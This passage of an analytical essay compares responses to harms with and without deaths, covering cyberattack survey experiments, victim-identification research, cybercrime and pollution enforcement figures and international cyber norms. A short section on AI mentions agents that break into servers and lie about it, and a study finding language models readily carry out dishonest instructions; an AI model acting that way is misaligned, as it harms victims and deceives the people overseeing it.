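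Economic damage can also make people want a harsher response. In *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace* (2023), Leal and Musgrave used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge made-up incidents whose features vary at random, to estimate the effect of each feature separately. Americans mostly wanted to answer a cyberattack with a cyberattack, but they became more willing to escalate as economic damage or casualties rose. According to The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022), respondents thought billions of dollars of damage warranted the same retaliation as several deaths. Leal and Musgrave found "no bright line" between severe and less severe attacks, which is hard to reconcile with a threshold at the first death.

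If "several" means five deaths and "billions" means $2 billion, respondents treated one death like a loss of $400 million. That is well over a hundred times the roughly £2 million at which British transport planners value preventing a death. The comparison is crude, because people can choose the same form of retaliation for two quite different harms. But it suggests that the public does respond to large financial losses, though it gives them far less weight relative to deaths than the planners do.

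### Unknown attackers

In *Responding to uncertainty*, Hedgecock and Sukin (2023) varied the means, scale and timing of an attack and the certainty about who did it. They found high support for retaliation regardless of scale. Support depended most on how covert the attack was, meaning how sure the authorities were of the culprit and when they found out. This favours the tracing explanation.

*Cyberattacks and public opinion*, an experiment with 2,025 Americans, also found less support for retaliation when the attacker's identity was less certain. Respondents gave allies the benefit of the doubt more readily than rivals, however. Kreps and Das, by contrast, found no difference between a culprit who was "probably" responsible and one who was "almost certainly" responsible. They suspected that many people do not distinguish between the two phrases.

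The labels people give attacks follow a similar pattern. In *Public Opinion and Cyberterrorism*, Shandler, Kostyuk and Oppenheimer (2023) asked 3,036 people in the same three countries whether various incidents were cyberterrorism. Respondents were reluctant to use the word for attacks by unknown actors or groups of hackers. They applied it more readily to the theft and publication of sensitive data than to attacks that caused physical explosions. This is surprising for a harm without casualties, but a data leak is also a more typical cyber incident than an explosion, so some respondents may have been judging the "cyber" half of the word.

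### One child or millions

The best-known evidence that people care more about victims they can see and name comes from research on charitable giving. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006, *Sympathy and callousness*) paid 121 people on a Pennsylvania campus $5 each to fill in a survey, then gave them a letter inviting them to donate some of the money to Save the Children. Some letters had statistics about hunger in Africa, and others had a picture and short description of one little girl. People who read about the girl gave $2.83 on average, compared with $1.17 for those who read the statistics.

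Half of the participants first read a short lesson explaining that people tend to react more to individuals than to statistics. The lesson made participants less generous overall. It cut donations to the girl to $1.36 and left donations to the statistical victims almost unchanged, at $1.26. If the same is true of punishment, campaigns that teach the public that statistical victims are worth as much as identifiable ones could backfire.

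Later work found that identifying a victim has a much weaker effect on helping than earlier studies suggested. A 2016 meta-analysis of 41 studies found an average correlation of 0.05 between the two, which means that identification explained about 0.25% of the variation in help. The correlation was slightly higher for a single victim (0.10), and identifying a whole group seemed, if anything, to reduce giving.

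Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, reanalysed that pool of studies and found signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results. They then repeated the campus experiment online with a much larger sample and found no effect. The type of victim could explain at most 0.3% of the variation in donations. In their view, people are mainly insensitive to the number of victims and give about the same for one child as for millions.

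A second replication had a similar outcome. *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024) repeated an experiment by Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov, this time with 2,003 Americans. In the original, a single child with a name and a face attracted more help than an anonymous child or a group. Majumder and colleagues found no difference in help between one identified child and one unidentified child.

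Neither replication is conclusive. Donations in the replication by Maier and colleagues were hypothetical, whereas the people on the Pennsylvania campus gave away dollar bills they had just earned. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis covering 13,259 people, still reports that help falls as the group of victims grows. But it largely pools the same kind of published studies, so any bias in them would also affect its results. Giving a victim a name and a face probably has a small effect on donations, and may have none outside the particular appeals that produce it.

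This weakens one mechanism behind the casualty explanation more than the explanation itself. In the experiment by Kreps and Das, support for airstrikes rose sharply when people died, even though the victims were not identified. But if people are insensitive to numbers, a harm whose thousands of deaths show up only in statistics will draw too weak a response even when everyone accepts the statistics.

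Identifying the wrongdoer may also matter. Small and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people felt angrier at an identified culprit than at an unidentified one, and so punished the identified one more harshly.

### Fraud against street crime

Criminologists have asked the public to rate the seriousness of crimes since the 1960s. The largest such study is the National Survey of Crime Severity, which Marvin Wolfgang and colleagues published in 1985 from interviews with about 60,000 Americans in 1977. Respondents scored each offence relative to a bicycle theft, so a score twice as high is supposed to mean the offence is twice as serious.

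A bomb that killed twenty people in a public building scored 72. A factory that knowingly polluted a city's water, killing twenty people, scored 39, the same as a man who stabbed his wife to death. The offender and the death toll were known in both the bombing and the pollution case, so tracing cannot explain the gap between them. The gap could reflect the difference between a violent death and a slow poisoning, as the casualty explanation would have it. It could also reflect intent, because the bomber wanted to kill people, whereas the factory's managers accepted the risk to save money. Criminal law also treats intent as an aggravating factor, and most people would defend that, but it is harder to defend treating twenty deaths by poisoning as no worse than one fatal stabbing.

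Older surveys supported the idea that people don't take white-collar crime very seriously. In 1974 Peter Rossi and colleagues reported how 200 adults in Baltimore rated the seriousness of 140 offences, and most white-collar offences ranked low. Francis Cullen and colleagues repeated the survey in a small Illinois town and published the results in 1982. Ratings had risen more for white-collar crimes than for any other category, but respondents still considered most of them less serious than other offences. The exceptions were white-collar crimes that physically hurt people, such as selling contaminated food, which respondents rated as very serious.

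More recent surveys have found a harsher view of fraud. Nicole Leeper Piquero and colleagues reported in 2008 that American adults considered white-collar crimes at least as serious as street crimes. The National White Collar Crime Center, a non-profit that trains investigators, surveyed about 2,500 Americans in 2010 and found that they rated white-collar crimes slightly more serious on average than traditional ones. Respondents also judged organisations and high-status offenders more harshly than individuals and low-status offenders.

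These averages depend on which crimes the researchers choose, since people judge a large embezzlement to be worse than shoplifting but not as bad as murder. Even so, the surveys make it hard to argue that the public excuses fraud because it causes no physical injury. They also bear on the power explanation. If rich and powerful offenders get off lightly, this is apparently against the public's wishes, so the leniency must arise somewhere between public opinion and the courts.

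### When a machine does the wrong

People may judge an AI agent's misconduct differently from a hacker's because the wrongdoer is software. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (2023), Yochanan Bigman and colleagues ran eight studies in which a company's hiring process discriminated against women. The company and the harm to the women were the same whether a human recruiter or an algorithm was responsible. People were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated, and less inclined to hold the company responsible or legally liable.

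People were less outraged because they did not think the algorithm was prejudiced. This fits the theory of dyadic morality, in which perceived intent matters (Kurt Gray is an author of both papers). It also suggests the effect may be limited. People had little reason to attribute motives to a program that sorts job applications, but an agent that breaks into a server and then lies about it looks more like it has intentions. Bigman and colleagues did not test such a case, so it is unclear whether people would also be less outraged by the breakouts of 2026.

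People can also hold themselves to weaker norms when they delegate to a machine. Nils Köbis and colleagues, in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025), ran 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. Most of the studies used a test of honesty in which participants roll a die and report the number, and higher numbers earn more money. About 95% of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Among those who had to let a machine report for them, about three quarters stayed honest when they gave it explicit rules, such as "if the die shows 3, report 3". Only 12% to 16% were honest when they instead set a dial somewhere between accuracy and profit.

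The only harm was the loss of a few coins from a research budget, yet nearly everyone obeyed the norm against lying when they had to tell the lie themselves. The dial let them profit from a lie without stating one. This matters for AI agents because people usually give an agent a goal and leave the steps to it. Köbis and colleagues also found that language models were much more likely than human agents to carry out plainly dishonest instructions. The models they tested are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often, but a model can refuse a dishonest instruction only if the user gives one.

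### From answers to enforcement

Vignettes, the short invented cases that respondents read, leave out most of what makes enforcement hard. They state who caused the harm (or how sure the authorities are), what the damage was and often the motive. A respondent gives up nothing by demanding a severe penalty, whereas a prosecutor who pursues a fraud for three years has to drop other cases. Most of the cyberattack experiments also ask about missiles and sanctions, which have little bearing on how a court would sentence a hacker or a regulator would fine a software company.

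Vignettes may also understate the effect of casualties, because respondents read about a data theft as carefully as they read about a massacre. Outside the laboratory, a fatal derailment attracts far more attention than a data theft.

Real cases are also hard to interpret. Shandler and colleagues cite a 2020 attempt to add chlorine to Israel's water supply, reportedly by hackers linked to Iran. Nobody was hurt, and Israel's public response was muted, as the lethality threshold would predict. But about two weeks later a cyberattack disrupted an Iranian port, and press reports attributed it to Israel. A government can retaliate in secret, so public opinion, which the experiments measure, may not predict its response.

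Experiments can put a rough limit on how much public feeling could matter. In the earlier example of a crime with a 2% chance of punishment, whether people are squeamish about deaths would mostly affect the last two steps, charging and conviction. If prosecutors and courts took the crime so seriously that both rates doubled, the chance of punishment would be 2% × 2 × 2 = 8%, and 92% of offenders would still escape punishment.

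## Cybercrime and state hacking: enforcement records and international norms

Victims reported 1,008,597 internet crimes to the FBI in 2025 and put their losses at $20.877 billion, 26% more than in 2024, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Fraud accounted for about 85% of the losses, including $8.6 billion lost to fake investments. The figure for ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, is only $32 million, because it usually leaves out lost business and some companies report no loss at all. The same method would leave out most of the £1.9 billion cost of the attack on Jaguar Land Rover.

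The FBI reports arrest figures only for individual operations, such as about 175 arrests in India in 2025, mostly at fraudulent call centres. In 3,900 cases, its staff asked banks to stop a transfer, and the banks froze $679 million. That was 58% of what the thieves had tried to take, but only about 3% of the year's losses. Staff warned 3,780 victims of investment scams and referred 38 of them to a specialist for suicide intervention.

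### Losses and arrests

Spanish police recorded 488,426 cybercrimes in 2025, nearly nine in ten of them frauds, and solved 14.6%, according to La Moncloa's *In 2025, cybercrime accounted for almost 20% of all crime in Spain* (2026). They arrested or investigated 19,876 people, about four for every hundred crimes. Three quarters of these people were Spanish, which probably reflects whom Spanish police can reach more than who attacks Spaniards.

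Rates for hacking alone are much lower. In Britain, 199 offences under the Computer Misuse Act reached a first court hearing in the year to March 2024, according to an official answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament. That is about 0.5% of the 40,832 reported offences that the technology news site DIGIT gives for that year, and 0.02% of the million incidents, reported or not, that the national crime survey estimated. Both percentages are rough, since courts mostly hear cases from earlier years and one defendant may face several charges. The next year, 197 offences reached a first hearing. The Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026) gives no newer rate, because it omits fraud and computer misuse while the police move to a new reporting system.

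The best-known American estimate of how often cybercrime leads to an arrest comes from *To Catch a Hacker*, a 2018 paper by Eoyang, Peters and colleagues for the think tank Third Way. In 2016, state and local police made 581 arrests for hacking, and the Secret Service made 251 for cybercrime. The FBI no longer published its own number, so they assumed it was similar to those of the two previous years, 105 and 49. Their total was 871 to 927, although the parts seem to add up to 881 to 937. Dividing by the 298,728 complaints the FBI received that year gave a rate of 0.31%. Since only about one victim in six reports a cybercrime, they put the true rate closer to 0.05%.

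The arrest rate compares arrests that are mostly for hacking with complaints about everything from ransomware to parcels that never arrived. If we count only the 193,700 complaints that Eoyang and colleagues regarded as serious attempts at a breach, the rate rises to almost 0.5%, close to the recent British figure. Not every arrest leads to a conviction, however. No American agency publishes the data needed for a proper update. According to TechTarget's *The prosecution gap*, the most current federal analysis dates from 2024 and counts 2,590 people whom federal courts sentenced between 2014 and 2021 for crimes involving hacking, cryptocurrency or the dark web, or about 320 a year.

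### What a hacker can expect

Third Way's rate is good enough for a rough expected sanction. In May 2026 an American court sentenced Deniss Zolotarjovs, who negotiated for ransomware gangs, to eight and a half years in prison. If every arrest led to a sentence of that length, the expected sanction for one reported crime would be

0.0031 × 8.5 years × 365 ≈ 10 days in prison

If unreported crimes are included, it would be a day and a half. Both numbers are too high, because some people who are arrested go free, and other recent sentences TechTarget lists are as short as three years.

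According to the *Bundeslagebild Cybercrime*, the annual report of Germany's federal police (BKA), 7% of the ransomware victims who said in 2025 whether they had paid had done so, and the average payment was $456,335. An attack therefore brought in about 0.07 × $456,335 ≈ $32,000 on average. Suppose the attacker would want $200,000 to spend a year in prison, so that eight and a half years would cost him $1.7 million. The attack is then worthwhile unless his chance of punishment is above 32,000 / 1,700,000, or about 1.9%. This is six times Third Way's rate but not out of reach, since police in England and Wales bring charges in 10.5% of robberies.

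An average rate is misleading for an individual, though. A hacker who commits a hundred crimes, each with an independent 0.31% chance of arrest, has a 27% chance of being arrested at least once (1 − 0.9969¹⁰⁰). The average also includes hackers whose governments protect them, and their chance of arrest is close to zero however many crimes they commit, as long as they stay at home.

### Where the offender lives

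German police record cybercrimes committed inside the country separately from those committed abroad or in an unknown place. They count a crime as cleared when they identify at least one suspect. In 2025 they cleared 31.4% of the domestic cybercrimes but only 2.0% of the others. *Pressekonferenz zur Polizeilichen Kriminalstatistik in Bayern für 2025*, by Bavaria's interior minister (Herrmann, 2026), gives clearance rates for many kinds of crime in the state, so readers can compare offences with and without casualties that the same police force investigated.

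| Offences in Bavaria, 2025 | Cleared |
|---|---|
| Offences against life, including attempts | 95.4% |
| Violent crime | 85% |
| Internet crime committed inside Germany | 60.2% |
| Theft | 43.5% |
| Home burglary | 23.1% |
| All crimes from abroad or an unknown place (three quarters of them online) | 4.8% |
| Attacks on computers and data from abroad or an unknown place | 1.9% |

The top of the table fits the casualty explanation. But police cleared domestic internet crime almost three times as often as home burglary, and neither causes casualties. The largest drop in clearance rates is between domestic internet crime and internet crime from abroad.

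Some of this drop is an artefact of how police classify cases. When they don't know where an offender was, they file the case as foreign, so unsolved cases accumulate in that category. The BKA acknowledges that the location is unknown in the great majority of foreign cases. Pooling all German cybercrimes gives a clearance rate of about 13%, close to Spain's. Foreign cases are still hard to solve, because obstacles the BKA describes, such as legal hurdles and unhelpful governments, can stop a promising investigation before it identifies a suspect.

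Bodily harm does not guarantee enforcement either. By the end of March 2026, police in England and Wales had brought charges in only 3.4% of the rapes recorded in the preceding 12 months. That rate will rise as investigations finish. For rapes recorded two years earlier, it rose from 2.6% to 4.6% within a year, according to the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2024 to 2025*. Even so, it is below the rate for robbery. About half of the rape cases ended because of difficulties with evidence, so the weakest step toward punishment here comes after police have a suspect.

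*Police 100 Times More Likely Than Average Person to Be Convicted* (Williamson, 2025), an analysis for the British outlet Novara Media, supports the tracing explanation. It found that 42% of the people convicted of cybercrimes in 2024 were police officers or staff who had misused police databases. Looking up an ex-partner's address is far less harmful than stopping a car factory for five weeks, but police employees have to log in under their own names, and their employer can both check the records and investigate the crime. British courts evidently do punish computer crime without casualties when the offender is identified and brought before them. An AI developer whose agent breaks into another company's server is more like the police employee than like a ransomware gang, because the developer is easier to trace.

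### Two deaths, and billions lost without any

A few cyberattacks have been linked to deaths, which makes it possible to test the casualty explanation while comparing hacks only with other hacks.

In September 2020 ransomware disabled about thirty servers at Düsseldorf University Hospital, and the hospital stopped admitting emergency patients. An ambulance carrying a 78-year-old woman with a ruptured artery had to drive to Wuppertal, about 30 kilometres away, and she died after a delay of roughly an hour. Prosecutors in Cologne opened a negligent homicide inquiry but dropped that part of the case two months later. A homicide conviction required proof that the delay made the difference, and they concluded that she was so ill she would probably have died anyway.

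Even some extortionists apparently accepted a norm against killing patients, or at least thought it prudent to appear to. The attackers addressed their ransom note to the university, not the hospital, and when police told them that they had endangered patients, they handed over the decryption key without payment. Months earlier, the gang behind the ransomware, DoppelPaymer, had told journalists that it avoided hospitals and would unlock any it hit by mistake.

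Police did not act against the gang until early 2023. Officers in Germany and Ukraine searched the homes of two suspected members, and German authorities published wanted notices for three more, who were apparently in Russia. By then the investigation covered hundreds of victims, most of them businesses. The woman's death had briefly raised the possibility of a more serious charge but had not brought anyone closer to trial.

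The second case is the attack on Synnovis, which analyses blood for several large London hospitals. In June 2024 a Russian-speaking gang, Qilin, encrypted its systems, and the hospitals postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments. A year later King's College Hospital confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption, and that a long wait for a blood test result was one of several contributing factors. No arrests had been announced by then. Qilin was the second most frequently reported ransomware in the United States in 2025, according to the FBI, and was among the five most common in Germany. Cancelled operations and a shortage of blood were enough for the British government to propose a tougher cyber security law a few weeks after the attack, eleven months before the public heard about the death.

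NotPetya is not known to have killed anyone. In June 2017 Russian military hackers disguised it as ransomware and hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. Victims could not recover their files even if they paid. It spread to companies around the world, including the shipping line Maersk and the drugmaker Merck, and the White House estimated the damage at $10 billion. Within eight months, Britain, the United States and several allies had publicly blamed the Russian military. American and European sanctions followed, and in October 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian officers. This was a much stronger response than either hospital attack drew, but it put nobody in prison because Russia does not extradite its citizens.

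The Binance theft also caused no casualties. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange, equivalent to 30% of all losses reported to the FBI in 2025. The FBI blamed North Korean hackers within weeks, The Record reported in November. Britain, by contrast, has still not named anyone for the attack on Jaguar Land Rover after more than a year. Quick attribution does not lead to quick arrests, however. North Korean hackers stole $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025, and TechTarget reports indictments but no arrests.

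In these four cases the response varied with the size of the damage and the identity of the attacker, and deaths made little visible difference. A state that causes billions of dollars of damage can expect public accusations from other governments and indictments of its officers, who can ignore the charges by staying at home. Gang members can expect raids if they live in a cooperative country. Data from Orange Cyberdefense, a security company, show the same division, with police mostly responding to extortion and hacking with arrests and governments mainly using sanctions against espionage and state-aligned hackers.

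Four cases can't settle the matter, and the two deaths were a poor test of the casualty explanation. Each was a single patient who was already ill, and the attack was either not linked to the death or was one factor among several. They were closer to statistical deaths than to the deaths of the passengers at Carmont. *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) estimated that ransomware attacks on American hospitals killed between 42 and 67 elderly patients from 2016 to 2021. No one can say which patients they were, and few people outside the field have heard of these deaths. If hackers derailed a full train, the public would certainly react more strongly, but it is less clear whether the police would be any better at reaching the hackers.

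Authorities have partly adapted by disrupting the parts of criminal operations they can reach. In February 2024, police from ten countries seized the servers of LockBit, a ransomware gang that had extorted more than $500 million, and ransom payments to the gang fell by 79% in the following months. Its alleged leader is believed to be in Russia. The expected sanction doesn't include the damage such operations do to gangs. But TechTarget cites a count of 138 active ransomware groups in 2025, up from 98 the year before, so the ransomware business as a whole evidently survived.

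### What states have promised each other

Many of the most damaging attacks come from governments or from criminals whom governments protect, so much depends on what states expect of one another. In 2015 a UN group of government-appointed experts, including some from the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for peacetime. These include that states should not damage critical infrastructure that serves the public, should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful hacking, and should help each other after an attack. The G20 endorsed the result. The political scientist Joseph Nye writes in *Normative Restraints on Cyber Conflict* (2017) that the work of UN expert groups rarely gets that far.

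These norms protect certain targets, so an attack on a power station breaches them even if nobody is hurt. Nye considered protecting targets more practical than banning weapons, because whether a program is a weapon depends on what its user intends.

In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 Ukrainians for several hours. Many governments and experts attributed the attack to Russia, a member of the group that had just agreed to the norms. Nobody raised it as a possible breach, because the norms were so new that even the critics forgot to mention them. If anyone had, Russia might have argued that a peacetime norm didn't cover its conflict with Ukraine.

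The next expert group failed to agree on a report in June 2017, mainly because its members disagreed about how the law on self-defence and countermeasures applies to hacking. The UN then ran two rival processes, one backed by Russia and the other by the United States. Both reaffirmed the eleven norms in 2021. After hackers attacked hospitals during the pandemic, one also singled out health care as infrastructure that needed protection, so in this case a threat to lives does seem to have made a norm more specific. In July 2025 states agreed to replace the temporary groups with a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, which was due to start in 2026. After ten years of talks, states had kept the original norms but hadn't made any of them binding or created a body to decide who had broken them.

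### The "scale and effects" test

Casualties matter more in the law on when a state may fight back. The UN Charter allows a state to use force in self-defence after an armed attack. The *Tallinn Manual* (2013, expanded in 2017) is the best-known attempt to apply this rule to hacking. International lawyers wrote it at the invitation of a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, and it isn't legally binding. Under its test, whether a hack amounts to an armed attack depends on its "scale and effects", a phrase from the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment on American support for rebels in Nicaragua.

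The lawyers agreed that a hack can qualify as an armed attack if it kills or seriously injures a number of people or causes significant damage to property. They disagreed about a hack that does neither but is still catastrophic, such as one that crashes a major stock exchange. Some thought financial loss could never be enough, while others looked at how bad the consequences were. The French government took the second view in a 2019 paper, accepting that considerable economic damage could amount to an armed attack.

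The test therefore gives deaths special weight but does not require them. The derailment in the experiment by Shandler and colleagues might qualify, but the theft of card details would not. The Binance theft would fail on a strict reading, despite its size. NotPetya is harder to classify because it made tens of thousands of computers unusable without physically breaking them, and the lawyers disagreed about whether loss of function counts as damage. No government claimed a right to use force in response to it.

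This threshold exists to limit wars, so I would not read it as evidence that states excuse hacking that causes no casualties. A high threshold for airstrikes makes sense even if one condemns such hacking. States can still respond to it by expelling diplomats, imposing sanctions and prosecuting. The survey experiments found a similar pattern in public opinion, where deaths raised support for airstrikes but not for sanctions.

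### A treaty that few states have ratified

Governments have made more formal progress on fighting cybercrime than on limiting their own hacking. The UN General Assembly adopted the Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024, after Russia proposed such a treaty, and states began signing it in Hanoi in October 2025. Countries that join must outlaw hacking and several other online offences, and must help each other collect electronic evidence of serious crimes. By mid-2026 the convention had 74 signatories but only three ratifications, according to TechTarget. It needs 40 ratifications to enter into force. Human rights groups oppose it because they fear repressive governments will use its evidence-sharing rules against dissidents.

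An older treaty, the Budapest Convention of 2001, has more than 80 members, but Russia and China are not among them. If both joined the new treaty, prosecutors would gain a channel for requests that now often produce no result, but they would probably not get many more defendants. It lets a state refuse to extradite its own citizens as long as it considers prosecuting them itself, and a government that shelters hackers can draw out that process. The treaty also deals with criminals, so it does little to restrain a state's own military hackers.

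### How long a norm takes

Nye thought patience was warranted. States took about two decades after Hiroshima to reach their first agreements to limit nuclear conflict, beginning with the partial test ban of 1963. He dated the cyber security problem from the late 1990s, when economies came to depend on the internet, so in 2017 it was also only about two decades old. He expected states to become more restrained gradually, out of fear of unforeseen consequences, concern for their reputations and pressure at home.

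Brian Mazanec, who wrote a book on norms for new weapons, is much more pessimistic in *Bad News*. He argues that a norm spreads only if states think it serves their interests. At the Hague conference of 1899, Russia wanted to ban weapons that it had not mastered, whereas Britain wanted to keep the option of bombing from the air because its army was small. The conference banned bombing from balloons for just five years. It banned poison gas indefinitely, but Britain and Germany both used gas in the First World War. Mazanec thinks a norm against hacking is even less likely to spread, because secrecy makes it hard for states to judge what they would be giving up, some states depend on the internet much less than others, and it is too late to set a precedent of restraint.

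The record since then looks more like Mazanec's forecast. Nearly three decades after Nye's starting point, states have voluntary norms and a cybercrime treaty that is not in force. Over a similar span, nuclear diplomacy produced the test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the first limits on American and Soviet missiles. Nye can fairly reply that he promised no timetable, but he also wrote that nobody can measure time in the life of a norm and that progress may reverse, so almost no record could prove him wrong.

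The best counterexample to Mazanec is the September 2015 agreement between China and the United States not to steal trade secrets by hacking for the benefit of their companies. The security firm FireEye reported a steep fall in Chinese intrusions by 2016, although the fall had begun before the agreement. American prosecutors had charged five Chinese officers in 2014, and Washington was threatening sanctions. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise. A norm against a bloodless harm apparently had some effect for a while, because China risked American penalties if it ignored the norm. This is consistent with Mazanec's point about interests, but it also suggests that governments can change those interests without waiting for deaths.

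Nye's precedents, unlike hacking, involved weapons that had already killed many people. Atomic bombs killed well over 100,000 people in two cities before anyone negotiated a nuclear treaty, and gas killed about 90,000 soldiers before the Geneva Protocol of 1925 again prohibited its use. If those deaths made the norms strong, a strong norm against hacking may take much longer than two decades to develop. But the gas norm held on the battlefields of the Second World War partly because each side feared retaliation, and the test ban followed the Cuban missile crisis, which frightened leaders but killed few people. Bombing from the air killed hundreds of thousands of civilians in the Second World War, yet states did not agree on a treaty against indiscriminate bombing until 1977.

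## Pollution: enforcement records for a harm that kills without visible victims

Air pollution is a much better test than hacking of how authorities respond when a harm kills people but nobody can identify which deaths it caused, because hackers have killed too few people. Air pollution contributed to 7.9 million deaths in 2023, about one in eight worldwide, according to the Health Effects Institute's *State of Global Air* (2025). Fine particles in outdoor air accounted for 4.9 million, smoke inside homes for 2.8 million and ozone for 470,000. These figures overlap because many people breathe more than one pollutant.

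Many of these deaths come from legal pollution, such as smoke from a family's wood cooking fire or emissions from a power station that stays within its permit. The useful question is therefore how authorities treat polluters who break the law.

### Deaths without names

A statistical death is one that researchers infer from a difference in death rates, without knowing who died. They follow large groups of people for years, compare death rates in cleaner and dirtier places, and adjust for smoking, income and so on. The result is a relative risk, RR, the death rate in dirty air divided by the death rate in clean air. If D people die in a year, about D / RR would have died in clean air, so the number of deaths due to pollution is

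D − D / RR = D × (RR − 1) / RR

Suppose 10,000 adults die each year in a city whose air contains 15 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre, 10 more than the World Health Organization's guideline of 5. If those extra 10 micrograms raise the death rate by 8%, they account for 10,000 × 0.08 / 1.08 ≈ 741 of the deaths. If they raise it by 10%, they account for about 909.

The choice of relative risk strongly affects estimates of deaths from pollution. In November 2026 the European Environment Agency's *Updated data shows over 220,000 premature deaths* attributed 222,000 deaths in the EU in 2024 to fine particles above the guideline. The agency had just adopted higher relative risks and begun counting people from the age of 25 instead of 30, which also raised its estimates for every earlier year. The downward trend hardly changed, with deaths 57.2% lower than in 2005. Estimates for poorer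 countries vary even more. According to EconoTimes' *Study Estimates 9.43 Million Fewer Annual Deaths Under WHO PM2.5 Target* (2026), meeting the guideline in 136 low- and middle-income countries would prevent nearly twice as many deaths as the Health Effects Institute attributes to outdoor particles worldwide.

Nobody can name the 741 people in the example, because the figure is a difference between two totals. Pollution mostly kills through heart disease, strokes and lung disease, which also kill people who breathe clean air. The formula doesn't show whether pollution took ten years from each of 741 people or a few months from many more. Civil courts usually ask whether a cause was more likely than not, which roughly means a relative risk above 2. If risk rises 8% per 10 micrograms, pollution would have to exceed the guideline by about 90 micrograms to reach that threshold, which is roughly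 the level people in Delhi breathe. A claimant would still have to show which source of pollution was responsible.

Air pollution has had at least one visible victim. Ella Adoo-Kissi-Debrah, aged nine, lived near a busy London road and died of asthma in 2013. After a long campaign by her mother, a coroner found in 2020 that air pollution had contributed to Ella's death, and he urged the government to adopt stricter limits. Ministers later set a target of 10 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre for 2040, although a bill requiring them to set some target was already before Parliament. Ella's case drew wide press coverage, but nobody faced charges.

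Rob Nixon calls harm of this kind "slow violence". In *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor* (2011), he argues that people picture violence as a sudden event, so the press and politicians neglect poisons that kill over decades, mostly in poor communities. About 90% of deaths from air pollution occur in low- and middle-income countries, according to the Health Effects Institute. Nixon's explanation is broader than the casualty explanation because he attributes the neglect to delay and dispersal as much as to the lack of visible victims. It implies that an explosion at an empty refinery would get more attention than a working refinery that slowly gives its neighbours cancer.

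### Inspections, lawsuits and prison

The United States has the most complete enforcement figures. They come from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)'s *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results Report* (2026), which uses fiscal years ending in September. The EPA inspects sites and settles most violations itself through administrative orders, but it relies on Justice Department lawyers for serious civil cases and for crimes.

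| | 2016 | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspections | 9,462 | 7,998 | 3,201 | 5,940 | 8,611 | 8,296 |
| Civil cases concluded | 2,354 | 1,812 | 1,600 | 1,647 | 1,851 | 2,127 |
| Civil cases concluded in court | 104 | 96 | 84 | 73 | 60 | 49 |
| Criminal defendants charged | 183 | 108 | 113 | 114 | 121 | 156 |
| Years of prison imposed | 95 | 74 | 44 | 22 | 20 | 65 |

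From 2016 to 2025, American prosecutors charged 1,297 defendants in the agency's cases, and courts imposed a total of 713 years of prison. That averages less than seven months per defendant, although some defendants were companies, which cannot go to prison.

The agency calls 2025 a strong year, citing more concluded civil cases than in any of the previous eight years. Its critics point to the drop in new lawsuits. The Justice Department filed only 16 on the agency's behalf in the year after President Trump's second inauguration, according to the Environmental Integrity Project's *Environmental Enforcement Plummets in the First Year of Trump’s Second Term*. Reilly (2026), in *Watchdog*, reports 67 for Biden's first year and 86 for Trump's first year in 2017. The first year of President Obama's second term had more than 120.

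Most of the administrative cases are small. Inside Climate News' *The Trump EPA Is a Toothless Friend of Polluting Industries, Analysis Shows* found that over a third of the agency's administrative orders since Trump's return required water systems to finish their inventories of lead pipes. The median cost of complying with these orders was less than $600. The agency used to impose fines in about 60% of its administrative actions and only order compliance in the rest. Those proportions have reversed.

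Part of the change happened under Biden. Sellers, Nost and colleagues (2026), in *EPA's Enforcement Report Press Release*, count the concluded administrative cases in which the offender paid no federal penalty. The share works out at 29% in Biden's first year, 62% in his last and 69% in the first year of Trump's second term. Trump's officials look much more lenient in the cases they opened and closed within the year. The offender paid no federal penalty in 71% of those, compared with 18% in Biden's last year.

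Expected penalties were low even in a stricter year. American courts can fine a company about $68,000 for each day it violates the Clean Water Act, so three years of violations could in theory cost $75 million. But the average penalty in an administrative case was about $23,000 in Biden's last year and $16,000 in Trump's first year back. The Environmental Integrity Project found that more than 3,000 facilities had been in "significant noncompliance" with the Act for at least three years, and that only 2% of them had faced any enforcement action in the past year. Among almost 700 plants with long-standing, high-priority violations of air pollution law, 12% had faced action. These percentages probably understate how often violators face action, because plants that quickly fix their problems after an order drop off the list.

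### Europe's rules and its death toll

The EU has no equivalent of the EPA's annual tables, because each member state enforces the rules itself. A 2008 directive required governments to treat serious pollution as a crime but left the penalties to them. The European Commission evaluated the directive in 2020 and found few successful cases, low penalties and statistics too patchy to compare.

A stricter directive replaced it in 2024, and member states had until May 2026 to write it into national law. For the most dangerous intentional offences, such as illegal discharges, the maximum sentence must be at least ten years if somebody dies, and at least eight if the offence destroys a large or valuable ecosystem or does it lasting damage, even when nobody is hurt. For most other intentional offences it must be at least five years. The maximum fine for companies that commit the gravest offences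 must be at least 5% of worldwide turnover or €40 million. A death therefore still raises the required maximum sentence, but only by two years over that for severe ecological damage.

European courts have also punished governments. In 2021 France's highest administrative court ordered the state to pay €10 million for failing to clean up the air in several cities, and another €20 million the next year. The environmental groups that brought the case did not have to identify anyone the pollution had killed.

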